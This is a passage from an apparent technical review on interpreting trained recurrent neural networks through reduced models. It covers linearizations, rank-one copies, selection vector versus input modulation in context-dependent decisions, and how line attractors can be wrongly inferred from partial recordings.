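After a modifier, the displacement $h - h^*$ shrinks roughly exponentially. This suggests a model that needs no network state, only a word count in which modifiers leave a fading trace. With one set of modifier weights, it is

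$$z = b + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[\beta(x_t) + c(t)\,\beta^{\text{mod}}(x_t)\right], \qquad c(t) = \sum_{s} \alpha_s\, e^{-(t-s)/\tau_s},$$

where $s$ runs over the positions of the modifiers up to word $t$. Each modifier has its own strength $\alpha$ and time constant $\tau$. Every word has an ordinary weight $\beta$ and a second weight, $\beta^{\text{mod}}$, that matters only while a modifier is active. The full version has 400 modifiers and three sets of modifier weights.

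Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "bad" has an ordinary weight of −1 and a modifier weight of +2, and "not" has a strength of 1 and a time constant of four words. If "bad" comes immediately after "not", the trace is 0.78 and "bad" contributes $-1 + 1.56 = +0.56$, which is mildly positive. If "bad" comes ten words after "not", the trace has fallen to 0.08 and "bad" contributes −0.84, close to its usual −1.

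Maheswaranathan and Sussillo trained several versions of the model on the reviews and compared them with recurrent networks:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Word count | 93.57% | 89.47% |
| + emphasis on beginning and end | 93.99% | 89.57% |
| + emphasis on beginning and end, with separate word weights | 94.37% | 89.60% |
| + modifiers, using the ordinary word weights | 94.76% | 89.90% |
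| + modifiers, with separate word weights | 95.40% | 90.68% |
| + modifiers, beginning and end, all with separate word weights | 95.63% | 90.75% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 89.63% |
| LSTM | 95.05% | 91.59% |
| Update Gate RNN | 95.67% | 89.43% |
| Plain recurrent network | 92.96% | 89.55% |

On Yelp, the GRU beat the plain word count by 2.27 percentage points, and the full extended model recovered 2.06 of them, or just over 90%. When modifiers only rescaled the ordinary word weights instead of having separate weights, the model recovered about half of the gain, because "not" doesn't affect every word in proportion to its usual weight.

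The 90% figure applies only to the GRU on Yelp. On IMDB, the GRU was barely better than the word count, and the extended model beat the GRU by more than a point. The LSTM did better than both, and the extended model recovered only about 60% of the LSTM's gain over the word count.

The extended model has no line attractor, saddles or nonlinear state update. It adds up word weights exactly, whereas the network does so approximately. Its results show that a word count with short-lived modifiers is sufficient for an accuracy close to the GRU's, but they do not establish that the two behave alike. The GRU misclassified 4.16% of Yelp reviews and the model 4.37%, so they could disagree on as many as 8.5% of reviews.

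Someone could also have arrived at a similar model without studying a network. As Maheswaranathan and Sussillo acknowledge, Polanyi and Zaenen proposed in 2006 that words such as "not" shift the value of the words around them, and later researchers built classifiers on that idea. The extended model also learned its weights from the correct labels, not from the GRU's answers. The evidence connecting it to the GRU is the close approximation of $J^{\text{inp}}$ and the loss of context when the researchers removed the modifier directions. From the accuracy table alone, we could conclude that the extended model is a good classifier but learn little about how the network works.

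### Linear models that switch between fixed points

A single linear system cannot store three separate bits because it can have at most one isolated fixed point. Tasks like this need several linear approximations and a rule for switching between them. The usual rule is to linearize around the fixed point nearest the current state, but that point is not always the best choice, and a wrong choice adds to the errors that build up when the model runs on its own.

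Smith and colleagues trained a second network, the expansion network $E$, to make the choice. At each step it takes the linear model's current state $a_{t-1}$ and proposes a point $e_t$ to linearize around:

$$e_t = E(a_{t-1}), \qquad a_t = e_t + J^{\text{rec}}(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + J^{\text{inp}}(e_t)\,(u_t - u^*).$$

Here $u_t$ is the input and $u^*$ is a constant reference input, usually zero. Both Jacobians come from the recurrent network itself, so the linear model has no recurrent weights of its own. Smith and colleagues trained the recurrent network, the linear model and the expansion network together, minimizing

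$$\lambda_1 L_{\text{RNN}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{linear}} + \lambda_3 \sum_t \left|e_t - F(e_t,u^*)\right|^2 + \lambda_4 \sum_t \left|a_t - h_t\right|^2 .$$

The first two terms are the task errors of the recurrent network and the linear model. The third is zero only if every $e_t$ is a fixed point, and the fourth penalizes any difference between the two models' states. In the two artificial tasks, the fixed-point term had a weight of 100, the state-matching term had a weight of 10, and the task errors had weights between 1 and 3.

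In a three-bit memory task and a context-dependent integration task, the linear model ran on its own through whole trials and stayed close to the recurrent network. Its average error was much smaller than the standard method's, even though Smith and colleagues restarted the standard method from the true state at every step. But the trials had only 25 steps, so errors had much less time to build up than in a 175-word review.

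A drawback of joint training is that it also changes the recurrent network. After joint training on the three-bit task, the fixed points at the eight memories were only marginally stable, and marginally stable slow points had replaced the usual saddles between them. The same happened when Smith and colleagues started joint training from the weights of an already trained network. Their linear model therefore describes the jointly trained network well, but not the one they started with. On the context-dependent task, joint training preserved the main features, including a separate line attractor for each context.

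Although each update is linear, the sequence of updates in the combined model can be highly nonlinear, because the expansion network is nonlinear and can pick a different expansion point for every state. Whether the model uses this freedom depends on the data. Smith and colleagues also fitted a version to recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors were the same at every moment of every trial, so one linear system was enough for the fitted model.

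### A closed curve in place of a ring of fixed points

Marraffa and colleagues replace the flat slow directions of a linearization with an invariant manifold, a curved surface that the state never leaves once it gets there. Near a fixed point, the surface lines up with the slowest modes. Further away it can bend, and the motion on it can be nonlinear, so one equation for that motion can include several fixed points or a loop. If the surrounding dynamics pull the state onto the surface quickly, this equation describes nearly everything that happens after the first moments.

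With $\eta$ as the position along the slow directions and the columns of $V$ as those directions, the reduced model is

$$x = x^* + V\eta + g(\eta), \qquad \frac{d\eta}{dt} = p(\eta),$$

where $g$ and $p$ are polynomials. The first equation gives the shape of the surface, so it can turn $\eta$ back into a full network state and feed that state to the original readout. The researchers simulate the trained network and fit both polynomials to the simulated paths. They need to know at least one fixed point in advance, and the basic version assumes constant input and no noise.

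A fifth-degree polynomial in one variable reproduced the paths of the context-dependent decision network with an average error of about 3% when the sensory input was on. At one level of evidence, the input's direct push along the curve was toward the wrong choice, but the state began on the correct side of the boundary between the two choices and still reached the right one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the direction of that push determines the choice.

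Their method also changed the explanation of how one network remembers an angle. The network had 256 units and could do many tasks, one of which was to hold the angle of a stimulus through a delay and then report it. Earlier researchers had found slow points arranged in a circle and described them as a ring attractor, a closed line of fixed points with one for each angle. Marraffa and colleagues instead found a two-dimensional surface containing a closed curve with only two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. The rest of the curve consists of two paths from the unstable point to the stable one. The state moves along these paths so slowly that they look like a ring of fixed points.

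The simplest equation with this behaviour is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = -\varepsilon \sin\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the remembered angle. It has a stable point at 0° and an unstable one at 180°. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 and the delay lasts 100 time units, an angle of 90° drifts by less than 6°, which may not matter for the task. After 1,000 time units, it has drifted to about 40°. A true ring would hold the angle indefinitely. The two explanations therefore agree on short delays but differ on long ones, where a closed curve predicts errors that grow with time and point toward the same angle.

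The curve is to be expected mathematically, because almost any small change in a network's weights destroys a continuous ring of fixed points, but a closed curve survives if the state returns to the curve faster than it moves along it. This fits the simulations of Beiran and colleagues, in which random irregularities broke up an ideal ring and usually left two stable points.

The fitted equation is less exact than this argument, with a typical path error of around 10%. The unstable point that completes the curve also comes from this equation, as a zero of the fitted polynomial. Searching for a fixed point at the corresponding state of the full network would be a simple way to confirm it. Path errors can also exaggerate a mismatch. For the sine-wave network, the error was about 50% even though the frequency was almost exactly right, probably because the two oscillations gradually fell out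 of step.

### How few linear pieces are enough?

The piecewise-linear networks of Pals and colleagues make it possible to list every fixed point. Tamura and Tanaka (2026), in *From Redundancy to Minimality*, use a related type of network to ask how few linear pieces can reproduce a given set of fixed points. Their networks have 20 units, and only $P$ of them have a threshold. The state $y$ follows

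$$y_t = A\,y_{t-1} + W\,\phi_P(y_{t-1}) + c,$$

where $\phi_P$ sets each of those $P$ units to zero when it is negative and leaves the other units unchanged. Each pattern of active threshold units again corresponds to a region where the dynamics are linear, $y_t = F y_{t-1} + c$, and the only possible fixed point there is

$$y^* = (I - F)^{-1} c .$$

A region can therefore contain at most one isolated fixed point, so a model needs at least $Q$ regions to reproduce $Q$ isolated fixed points. Since $P$ threshold units have $2^P$ possible patterns, the model also needs at least $\log_2 Q$ threshold units. A three-bit memory with 27 fixed points, like the hand-built one with a separate group of units for each bit, needs at least 27 regions and five threshold units.

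This bound does not apply to a line attractor, where $I - F$ has no inverse and a single region can contain a line of fixed points. A linear model of sentiment could therefore store its running total in one region, while a memory for discrete bits needs many regions.

Training a network with the minimum number of threshold units often fails, so Tamura and Tanaka start with a larger one:

1. They train a network with ten threshold units, record the regions that it visits and calculate which of them contain fixed points.
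2. They make one threshold unit linear, which merges regions that differ only in whether that unit is active. They reject the change if it would put two fixed points in the same region.
3. They repeat this for every permitted combination of units and select the combinations that leave the fewest regions.
4. They copy the original weights and retrain, gradually making the selected units linear. During retraining, the reduced network learns to match the original's states and its pattern of active units.

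The tests covered four chaotic systems and two memory tasks, with 30 original networks for each. For the chaotic systems, a reduced network counted as a success if it had the right number of fixed points in the regions it visited and the smallest known number of regions. For the memory tasks, it needed one stable fixed point close to each combination of bits, and no others.

| Task | Fixed points required | Success with direct training | Success with reduction and retraining |
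|---|---|---|---|
| Chua system, 3 scrolls | 5 | 23% | 82% |
| Chua system, 4 scrolls | 7 | 3% | 49% |
| Chua system, 5 scrolls | 9 | 3% | 8% |
| Dadras system | 5 | 0% | 15% |
| 2-bit memory | 4 stable | 48% | 92% |
| 3-bit memory | 8 stable | 29% | 78% |

The low scores for the five-scroll and Dadras systems are mostly due to a shortage of candidates. Only five of the original networks for the five-scroll system and eight for the Dadras system led to any reduction that met the selection rules, and Tamura and Tanaka counted the rest as failures. Among the networks that produced candidates, the average success rate was roughly half. As with the two-unit networks of Schaeffer and colleagues, a small model can be sufficient for a task and still be very hard to find by training it on the task directly.

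Which units are made linear matters, as well as how many. For the three-scroll system, about 80% of the selected reductions succeeded when the researchers retrained them gradually without matching the original network's hidden states. When they made the same number of units linear but chose a different set from the same network, 21% succeeded. For the four-scroll system, the figures were 71% and 14%.

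A reduced network can have the right number of fixed points but in the wrong places. The reduced networks had fixed points close to 99% of the true ones for the three-scroll system, 96% for four scrolls, 81% for five scrolls and only 22% for the Dadras system. The larger original networks had not learned the Dadras system properly and also misplaced many of its fixed points, so their reduced versions could not be expected to correct the errors.

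In the memory tasks, Tamura and Tanaka compared the reduced and original networks with an ideal grid in which every bit sits at −1, 0 or +1, with stable memories at the corners and unstable points, or saddles, between them. For three bits, the successful reduced networks had 41% of the ideal saddles, compared with 28% for their originals. For two bits, the figures were 55% and 37%. Because the reduced networks were closer to the textbook mechanism than their originals, some of the reduced networks' saddles had no counterpart in the original.

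Retraining could also change the order in which the state moves between regions. In some of the chaotic systems, merging the original network's regions predicted transitions that formed loops, but the retrained network, despite having the predicted number of regions, moved back and forth along a simple chain. The same concern applies to the jointly trained networks of Smith and colleagues, because their saddles disappeared while the eight memories remained. Anyone using such a model to explain how the original switches between memories would need to compare the saddles and the routes, since the stable states can match perfectly even when the saddles and routes differ.

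## When a rank-one copy matches but works differently: the context-dependent decision task

Valente and colleagues fitted a rank-one network to a full-rank one, and the copy passes more tests than most reduced models. It matches the original's activity and choices, and when researchers silence the same units in both networks, both fail in the same context. But the two networks may select the relevant evidence in different ways. The argument that they do came partly from the researchers who built the copy, and it relies on a proof about what rank-one networks can and cannot change.

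### Two populations and a matching impairment

To find out how the copy selected evidence, Valente and colleagues sorted its units into populations by their fitted connectivity. Two of these populations had strong input weights from the context cues. In each context, the cues raise the gain of one population and lower the gain of the other, much as in the low-rank networks that Dubreuil and colleagues had trained.

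If this account is right, silencing one population should impair performance in one context but not the other. This happened in the copy, and it happened again when Valente and colleagues silenced the corresponding units in the full-rank network. They had not fitted the copy to data from a damaged network, so the procedure did not guarantee this match. They also could not have found the two populations from the full-rank network's own cue weights, because the groups did not stand out there.

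They also saw the same pattern of gain changes in the original network. They concluded from these results that the full-rank network "relies on the identified computational mechanism".

They ran a similar experiment on the networks fitted to monkey recordings. Silencing the units with small weights, 570 of 727 for one monkey and 389 of 574 for the other, had no significant effect on performance. But this experiment was done only in the fitted networks, so it does not show which neurons the monkeys need.

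### What the selection vector selects

Pagan, Tang and colleagues disputed this kind of conclusion in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* (2024). Jonathan Pillow, one of LINT's three authors, was among them. Their argument depends on a more exact definition of the selection vector than we have used so far.

Let $r$ be the displacement of the network's firing rates from a fixed point on a line attractor. Close to that point,

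$$\frac{dr}{dt} = M r + i,$$

where $M$ is the matrix of the linearized dynamics and $i$ is the effect of the input on the firing rates. One eigenvalue of $M$ is zero. Its right eigenvector $\rho$ points along the line, and its left eigenvector $s$ is the selection vector, scaled so that $s \cdot \rho = 1$. Because $s^{\top}M = 0$, multiplying the equation by $s^{\top}$ leaves

$$\frac{d(s \cdot r)}{dt} = s \cdot i .$$

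Only input can change $s \cdot r$, and every other mode decays. If $\rho$ has length one, a brief input pulse $i$ therefore shifts the state's resting point along the line by $s \cdot i$.

This distance can be very different from the initial movement along the line. In an example from Pagan and colleagues, $\rho = (1, 0)$, $s = (1, -1)$ and the pulse is $i = (1, 0.8)$. The pulse first moves the state one unit along the line. The recurrent dynamics then reverse most of that movement, and the state settles 0.2 units from where it began. Mante and colleagues saw the same kind of reversal for irrelevant evidence in their trained network.

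To do the task, a network needs $s \cdot i$ to be larger when a stream of evidence is relevant than when it is irrelevant. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two contexts, relevant minus irrelevant, and a bar for their average. Then

$$\Delta(s \cdot i) = \underbrace{\bar{s} \cdot \Delta i}_{\text{input modulation}} + \underbrace{\Delta s \cdot \bar{i}}_{\text{selection vector modulation}} .$$

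This is an algebraic identity, so it holds for any network with a line attractor in each context. In input modulation, the same pulse of evidence changes the firing rates differently in the two contexts. In selection vector modulation, the pulse changes the firing rates the same way in both contexts, but the recurrent connections preserve more of the change in one than in the other.

The identity also explains why a large effect of context on the input may be irrelevant to the task. Any change in $i$ orthogonal to $\bar{s}$, however large, contributes nothing to input modulation. Likewise, a network can respond strongly to irrelevant evidence without adding it up.

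### Why a rank-one network can only change its input

In the network equation, the context cue is a constant input. It shifts the fixed point, and the position of the fixed point determines the gain of each unit. Put these gains on the diagonal of a matrix $D$. A small change in activation, $\delta x$, changes the firing rates by $r = D\,\delta x$, so the linearized equation for the firing rates is

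$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -r + D J r + D I u .$$

The effective input is therefore $D I u$. For a rank-one network, $J = \frac{1}{N} m n^{\top}$, and multiplying the equation by $n^{\top}$ gives

$$\frac{d(n^{\top} r)}{dt} = \left(-1 + \frac{n^{\top} D m}{N}\right) n^{\top} r + n^{\top} D I u .$$

A line attractor requires the expression in brackets to be zero, so $n^{\top} D m / N = 1$. The equation then reduces to the one for $s \cdot r$ above, with $n$ in place of $s$, so the selection vector is proportional to $n$. The cue can change $D$, and therefore the effective input $D I$, but it cannot change $n$, which is a fixed set of weights.

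Only the length of $s$ could still vary, because it depends on how we measure distance along the line, which runs in the direction $Dm$. If the line has the same direction in both contexts, the length of $s$ can't vary either, because $Dm$ could only change in length, which would break the condition $n^{\top} D m / N = 1$ in one of the contexts. So a rank-one network of this kind has no selection vector modulation, as Pagan and colleagues prove in a slightly different way.

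Two units are enough to show this numerically. Let $m = (1, 1)$ and $n = (2, 2)$, which makes every recurrent weight equal to 1. The first stream of evidence enters through $I_1 = (1, 0)$ and the second through $I_2 = (0, 1)$. The units' gains are 0.9 and 0.1 in the first context, and 0.1 and 0.9 in the second. A tanh unit has a gain of 0.9 at an activation of about 0.33 and a gain of 0.1 at about 1.82, so suitable cues can produce both settings.

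In either context,

$$\frac{1}{N} n^{\top} D m = \frac{2(0.9) + 2(0.1)}{2} = 1,$$

and the network has a line attractor. The drive from the first stream to the latent variable $\kappa$ is $\frac{1}{N} n^{\top} D I_1$, which is 0.9 in the first context and 0.1 in the second. For the second stream, the values are 0.1 and 0.9. The network therefore adds up mostly the relevant evidence in each context. If we measure distance along the line by the change in $\kappa$, the selection vector is $n/N = (1, 1)$ throughout, and the entire difference of 0.8 is input modulation.

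This small network's line attractor points along $(0.9, 0.1)$ in the first context and $(0.1, 0.9)$ in the second, a turn of about 77 degrees. In the rats that Pagan and colleagues recorded, the corresponding directions differed by only 1.6 degrees on average. The turn does not affect the calculation, because the split into two kinds of modulation does not depend on the line's direction. Adding a third unit with a constant gain, and having that unit alone hold the total, would remove the turn.

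### What trained full-rank networks do

Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 full-rank networks, each with 100 units and different random starting weights, on a task they designed for rats. A rat hears 1.3 seconds of randomly timed pulses. Each pulse comes from the left or the right and is high or low in pitch. Depending on the context, the rat has to report which side played more pulses or which pitch was more common.

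In every network that had learned the task well, they found an approximate line attractor for each context. They then computed $s$ and $i$ in both contexts to measure how much each kind of modulation contributed. Most of the networks relied almost entirely on selection vector modulation. A rank-one copy of one of these networks would have to select evidence in a different way, even if it closely matched the original's activity.

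This is a strong objection to inferring a mechanism from a rank-one fit, but it does not prove that Valente and colleagues were wrong about their own network. The 1,000 networks are not the ones they copied and silenced, and the mixture varied from one network to another. Pagan and colleagues accordingly conclude only that the mechanisms of a rank-one copy and its original may differ. Calculating a particular original's selection vector in each context would settle the matter for that network.

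Training also produced only a small part of the possible range of mixtures. By altering the weights of trained networks, Pagan and colleagues built others with any mixture of mechanisms they chose, and these did the task too. In the standard analysis, their activity looked much like the recordings from rats and monkeys, whatever the mixture. So although training tends to produce selection vector modulation, networks can do the task and resemble the recordings without it.

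The timing of the response to a pulse does reveal part of the mixture. If context changes the input along the line, the position on the line differs between contexts as soon as the pulse arrives. If it changes the input at right angles to the line, or changes the selection vector, the difference builds up gradually as the state relaxes. In seven rats, this timing varied widely between animals and even between the two kinds of evidence in the same animal. The timing also predicted behaviour, with a correlation of −0.73 between the neural and behavioural measures. When the neural difference built up slowly, late pulses affected the rat's choices in much the same way in both contexts, as one would expect if the difference had too little time to develop.

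However, this method cannot separate the two slow possibilities, one of which is a form of input modulation. Rank-one networks therefore remain compatible with the rat data. They cannot reproduce what most of the trained artificial networks do, but that is not a reason to reject the rank-one account of the brain.

### How much depends on the choice of coordinates

Mante and colleagues had reported in 2013 that their trained network changed its selection vector. They linearized the equation for the activations $x$, before tanh, whereas the proof above uses the firing rates $r$, after it. For small displacements, the activation equation is

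$$\frac{d\,\delta x}{dt} = -\delta x + J D\,\delta x + I u .$$

Now $D$ multiplies the recurrent weights on the other side, and it does not multiply the input at all. The selection vector is $Dn$ instead of $n$, up to scale. The same two-unit network therefore gives two different descriptions:

| Coordinates | Context | Selection vector | Effect of the first stream on the units | Drive to $\kappa$ |
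|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rates | First | (1, 1) | (0.9, 0) | 0.9 |
| Firing rates | Second | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |
| Activations | First | (0.9, 0.1) | (1, 0) | 0.9 |
| Activations | Second | (0.1, 0.9) | (1, 0) | 0.1 |

The difference of 0.8 is entirely input modulation in firing-rate coordinates but entirely selection vector modulation in activation coordinates, even though the network and the drive to $\kappa$ are the same in both.

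Pagan, Valente and colleagues (2023), in *Brief technical note on linearizing recurrent neural networks*, worked out this relationship in general. Two of the note's four authors, Adrian Valente and Srdjan Ostojic, had also co-written the LINT paper. The two linearizations describe the same trajectories, since multiplying the activation equation by $D$ turns it into the firing-rate equation. They also give the same value of $s \cdot i$ for every input, and differ only in how they divide a context effect between $s$ and $i$.

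The argument for using firing-rate coordinates is that the analysis can give only one answer in activation coordinates. An external input enters the activation equation as $Iu$ in every context, so $\Delta i$ is always zero if the input weights are fixed. Every network that does the task, including every rank-one network, is then classified as using 100% selection vector modulation. Pagan and colleagues call such a result "characteristic of the type of analysis, not of the type of network". In firing-rate coordinates either term can be zero, so the result depends on the network. When they repeated the analysis of Mante and colleagues in these coordinates, trained networks still mostly used selection vector modulation. Valerio Mante and David Sussillo, who co-wrote the 2013 study, took part in this reanalysis.

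This is a good argument that firing-rate coordinates are more informative, but it doesn't establish that they are the true ones. The phrase "input modulation" can also still be misunderstood. In these models the evidence reaches the network in exactly the same form in both contexts, and context changes how strongly the receiving units inside the network respond to it.

Both sets of coordinates describe the network accurately, but they correspond to different experiments. If we raise the firing rate of the first unit in the two-unit network by a small fixed amount, the state moves equally far along the line in both contexts, because the selection vector for firing rates is $(1, 1)$ in each. If we inject a small fixed current into that unit, the state moves nine times as far in the first context as in the second.

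Although the label therefore depends on the coordinates, the networks differ in any coordinates. In a rank-one network whose line keeps its direction, the same small change in firing rates has the same lasting effect in every context. In a full-rank network with selection vector modulation, that effect can depend on the context. One could observe this difference without mentioning selection vectors.

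### A rank-three network that changes its selection vector

A rank-one network lacks an intermediate step between receiving evidence and adding it up. Zhang, Feng and Min (2025), in *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, showed this by building a rank-three network that has this step. One pair of connectivity vectors, $m_0$ and $n_0$, holds the running total. The other two pairs each relay one stream of evidence, so that a pulse first activates a relay variable and then passes to the total.

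The strength of the second step is

$$E_k = \frac{1}{N} n_0^{\top} D\, m_k$$

for relay $k$, and the selection vector is proportional to

$$n_0 + E_1 n_1 + E_2 n_2 .$$

The vectors in this sum are fixed, but $E_1$ and $E_2$ contain the gains in $D$. The cue can therefore change the vectors' relative weights and turn the selection vector. With only $m_0$ and $n_0$, the sum would have a single term, and the cue could not turn the selection vector.

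Zhang and colleagues used 30,000 units in three populations. The first receives the evidence and holds the total. The cues do not change its gains, so the effective input is the same in both contexts. The other two populations carry each relay signal to the total with opposite signs. For the relay of the first stream, the second population contributes negatively with a weight of about 0.61, and the third positively with a weight of 1.

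In the second context, the cue lowers the third population's average gain from 1 to about 0.61, so the two contributions cancel and none of the first stream reaches the total. In the first context, the cue lowers the second population's gain instead. This weakens the negative contribution and leaves the positive one intact, so the first stream's evidence reaches the total. The second stream has the opposite arrangement. The drive from input to total is about 0.70 for relevant evidence and zero for irrelevant evidence.

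For comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained 100 rank-one networks on the same task. In these networks, the effective input changed direction between contexts, but the selection vector did not, consistent with the proof.

Targeted dimensionality reduction, the standard method for recordings from this task, gave indistinguishable pictures of the two kinds of network. The method uses regression to find directions in the activity that represent the choice and each stream of evidence, then projects average activity onto those directions. Both networks showed a clear signal for irrelevant evidence. A network that filters its input can still show this signal, although many researchers would take it as a sign that the network does not filter. Input modulation only has to reduce the part of the input that lies along the selection vector, so the rest of the irrelevant evidence can remain visible in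 the activity without affecting the total.

### Signatures of a changing selection vector

In a network that relays evidence through many intermediate variables, most of the connections between the input and the total come after the evidence has entered, so context has more opportunities to act on those later connections than on the first one. Zhang and colleagues therefore predicted that networks with higher-dimensional connectivity would rely more on selection vector modulation.

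To test this, they trained 2,000 full-rank networks of 128 units with different penalties on large weights. Stronger penalties push the weight matrix closer to rank one. They measured its effective dimension as

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where $\sigma_1$ is the largest of the singular values $\sigma_i$. A rank-one matrix scores 1, and a matrix with $k$ equal non-zero singular values scores $k$. Among the networks that had a good approximation to a line attractor in both contexts, effective dimension and the share of selection vector modulation had a rank correlation of 0.92.

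This result bears on the dispute about LINT. "Full-rank" only means that nobody restricted the weights, so training can still make them nearly low-rank. A network with such weights can select evidence almost entirely by input modulation, and a rank-one copy of it could have the right mechanism. Pagan and colleagues started training from fairly strong random weights. A random 100-by-100 matrix of this kind has an effective dimension of about 25, which probably helps explain why their networks ended up so close to pure selection vector modulation.

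Weights are not available for a brain, so Zhang and colleagues also looked for a sign of effective dimension in the activity. They estimated how each unit responds over time to a single pulse. In a network with a low effective dimension, the two main types of response were a jump that decayed with the pulse and a rise that lasted, reflecting the total. A network with a high effective dimension also had units whose response peaked between the pulse and the choice, a pattern that can come from a relay but not from a mixture of the first two types.

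To measure this for the whole network, they decomposed all the pulse responses into a persistent component and a series of transient ones. The first transient component is mostly the decaying trace of the input. The later components' share of the transient variance had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the share of selection vector modulation.

The measure works because these trained networks have little activity unrelated to the task. Zhang and colleagues showed this by doubling the size of some networks with extra units that were active but had no effect on the choice. The mechanism stayed the same, but the measure became unreliable. Real brain areas probably contain a lot of such activity.

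They also built a pair of networks that no measure of unperturbed activity can distinguish. Each network has one relay that carries the first stream in both contexts and another that carries it only when it is relevant. In the first network, which uses input modulation, the total receives input from the second relay, so the selection has already happened when the evidence leaves the input. In the other network, which uses selection vector modulation, the total receives input from the first relay, and context changes the strength of that connection. Since both networks contain both relays, every unit in one has the same activity as its counterpart in the other. The networks differ only in the weights on the connections from the relays.

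### An eight-unit circuit and other reduced models

In *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* (2025), first released in 2022, Christopher Langdon and Tatiana Engel fitted a circuit of eight units to the activity of a larger trained network and gave each unit a fixed role. As Pagan and colleagues describe the early version, two units represent the choices, two represent the contexts, and four represent the evidence, with one for each direction of each stream. Each external input goes only to its own unit.

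In the fitted circuit, the context suppresses the units that carry irrelevant evidence, so little of it reaches the choice units. Langdon and Engel took this to be how the larger network works. Pagan and colleagues classify the idealized circuit as pure input modulation. They call the modulation indirect because the context acts on units that feed the choice units, rather than on the external input to the choice units.

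The agreement between these two quite different reduced models only weakly supports Valente and colleagues, because the shared mechanism may come from how the models were built rather than from how the original network works. A rank-one network can only use input modulation. The eight-unit circuit may have alternatives, but its units have fixed roles, with no separate relay between the evidence and the choice, which probably makes suppressing the evidence units the easiest solution to fit. Pagan and colleagues say it is not clear whether the result would change without those constraints.

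Other models belong partly to both categories. Timo Flesch and colleagues described a recurrent model in which four units each add up evidence of one sign from one stream. The cue switches off the two units for the irrelevant stream. A unit that is off neither responds to new evidence nor sustains its own activity, so the effective input and the selection vector both fall to zero. Pagan and colleagues count this as half input modulation and half selection vector modulation.

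### What the silencing experiment still supports

Valente and colleagues' experiment cannot determine which kind of modulation the original network uses, because both kinds can produce their result. A five-unit network can show this. Units 1 and 2 each receive one stream of evidence and always have a gain of 1. Unit 1 feeds unit 3, unit 2 feeds unit 4, and units 3 and 4 both feed unit 5, which excites itself just enough to hold a running total. All the weights are 1. The cue sets the gains of units 3 and 4 to 0.9 and 0.1 in the first context and swaps them in the second.

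In firing-rate coordinates, the first stream always enters as $(1, 0, 0, 0, 0)$. The selection vector is $(0.9, 0.1, 1, 1, 1)$ in the first context and $(0.1, 0.9, 1, 1, 1)$ in the second. The first stream's drive to the total is therefore 0.9 in the first context and 0.1 in the second, as in the two-unit network, but here the difference comes entirely from selection vector modulation.

Silencing unit 3 stops the first stream from reaching the total. In the first context, only a weak signal from the irrelevant stream remains, and the network chooses at chance. In the second context, the relevant stream still arrives through unit 4, and the network performs normally. If we remove units 1 and 2 and send the evidence straight to units 3 and 4, we get a rank-one network that uses pure input modulation. Silencing unit 3 in that network has exactly the same effect.

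The matching gain changes also do not distinguish the two mechanisms, because the gains in $D$ multiply both the external input, as $DI$, and the recurrent weights, as $DJ$. Either mechanism can therefore depend on a population whose gain is high in one context and low in the other.

The experiment does support the claims that the original needs different units in different contexts and that the copy can be used to identify them correctly. The prediction about the intervention could have failed, for instance if all the original's units had contributed equally in both contexts. The experiment also shows that a rank-one fit can reveal a division of labour that is hard to see in the original's weights. Testing whether the original selects evidence as the copy does requires an experiment for which the two mechanisms predict different results, such as making the same small change to firing rates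 in both contexts and comparing how far the total moves.

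## How different mechanisms produce the same outputs and the same activity

A reduced model can match a network on every trial and still work differently, because every trial ends. Two very small networks that add up numbers show how this happens. One is an adder with a single unit, which adds each new input $u$ to a stored total $s$:

$$s_t = s_{t-1} + u_t .$$

Its only eigenvalue is 1, so the total stays constant without input. Every value is therefore a fixed point, which makes this the simplest line attractor.

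The other network is a chain of five units. Each input enters the first unit, moves one unit along at every step and disappears after the fifth:

$$a^{(1)}_t = u_t, \qquad a^{(k)}_t = a^{(k-1)}_{t-1} \quad \text{for } k = 2, \dots, 5 .$$

The readout sums the five units. Without input, every unit in the chain is at zero after five steps from any starting state, so the chain's eigenvalues are all zero and its only fixed point is the zero state.

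Here is what the two networks do with the inputs 2, −1, 3, 1, −2 and 4:

| Step | Input | Adder's output | Units of the chain | Chain's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | −1, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3, −1, 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 1, 3, −1, 2, 0 | 5 |
| 5 | −2 | 3 | −2, 1, 3, −1, 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 7 | 4, −2, 1, 3, −1 | 5 |

The outputs agree for the first five steps, for any inputs, because the chain still contains every number it has received. At the sixth step the first input, 2, drops off the end of the chain, so the chain's output is 2 too low.

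Suppose a researcher tests the chain only on sequences of up to five inputs and fits a one-variable model, $y_t = \lambda y_{t-1} + b\,u_t$, to its outputs. The best fit, $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 1$, has no error. This reduced model is the adder, which has a line attractor that the chain lacks.

Comparing the model with all five units of the chain would have shown the difference, since one variable cannot reproduce five independent ones. Comparing internal activity is therefore a safer test than comparing outputs, but it can also fail.

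### A line attractor that was not there

*Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) compared the same two mechanisms in networks of 500 units. The recurrent weights of the line attractor network had one eigenvalue of 0.999 and 499 of 0.2, where a value of 1 would exactly cancel the decay of the units. The other network was a chain of 500 stages with an extra connection from each stage to the last, and all its eigenvalues were zero. Each stage was a pattern of activity across many units, so looking at units one at a time would not reveal the chain.

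They recorded 5% of the units in each network and fitted a linear model with five latent variables to each recording, using the true input. Both models reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained a line attractor.

To measure this, they used a line attractor score that earlier researchers had applied to recordings from the mouse hypothalamus:

$$\text{score} = \log_2 \frac{\tau_1}{\tau_2},$$

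where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are the two longest time constants. A score of 1 means that the slowest mode lasts twice as long as the next one, and the earlier researchers took anything higher as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both fitted models scored above 6, which means a ratio of more than 64.

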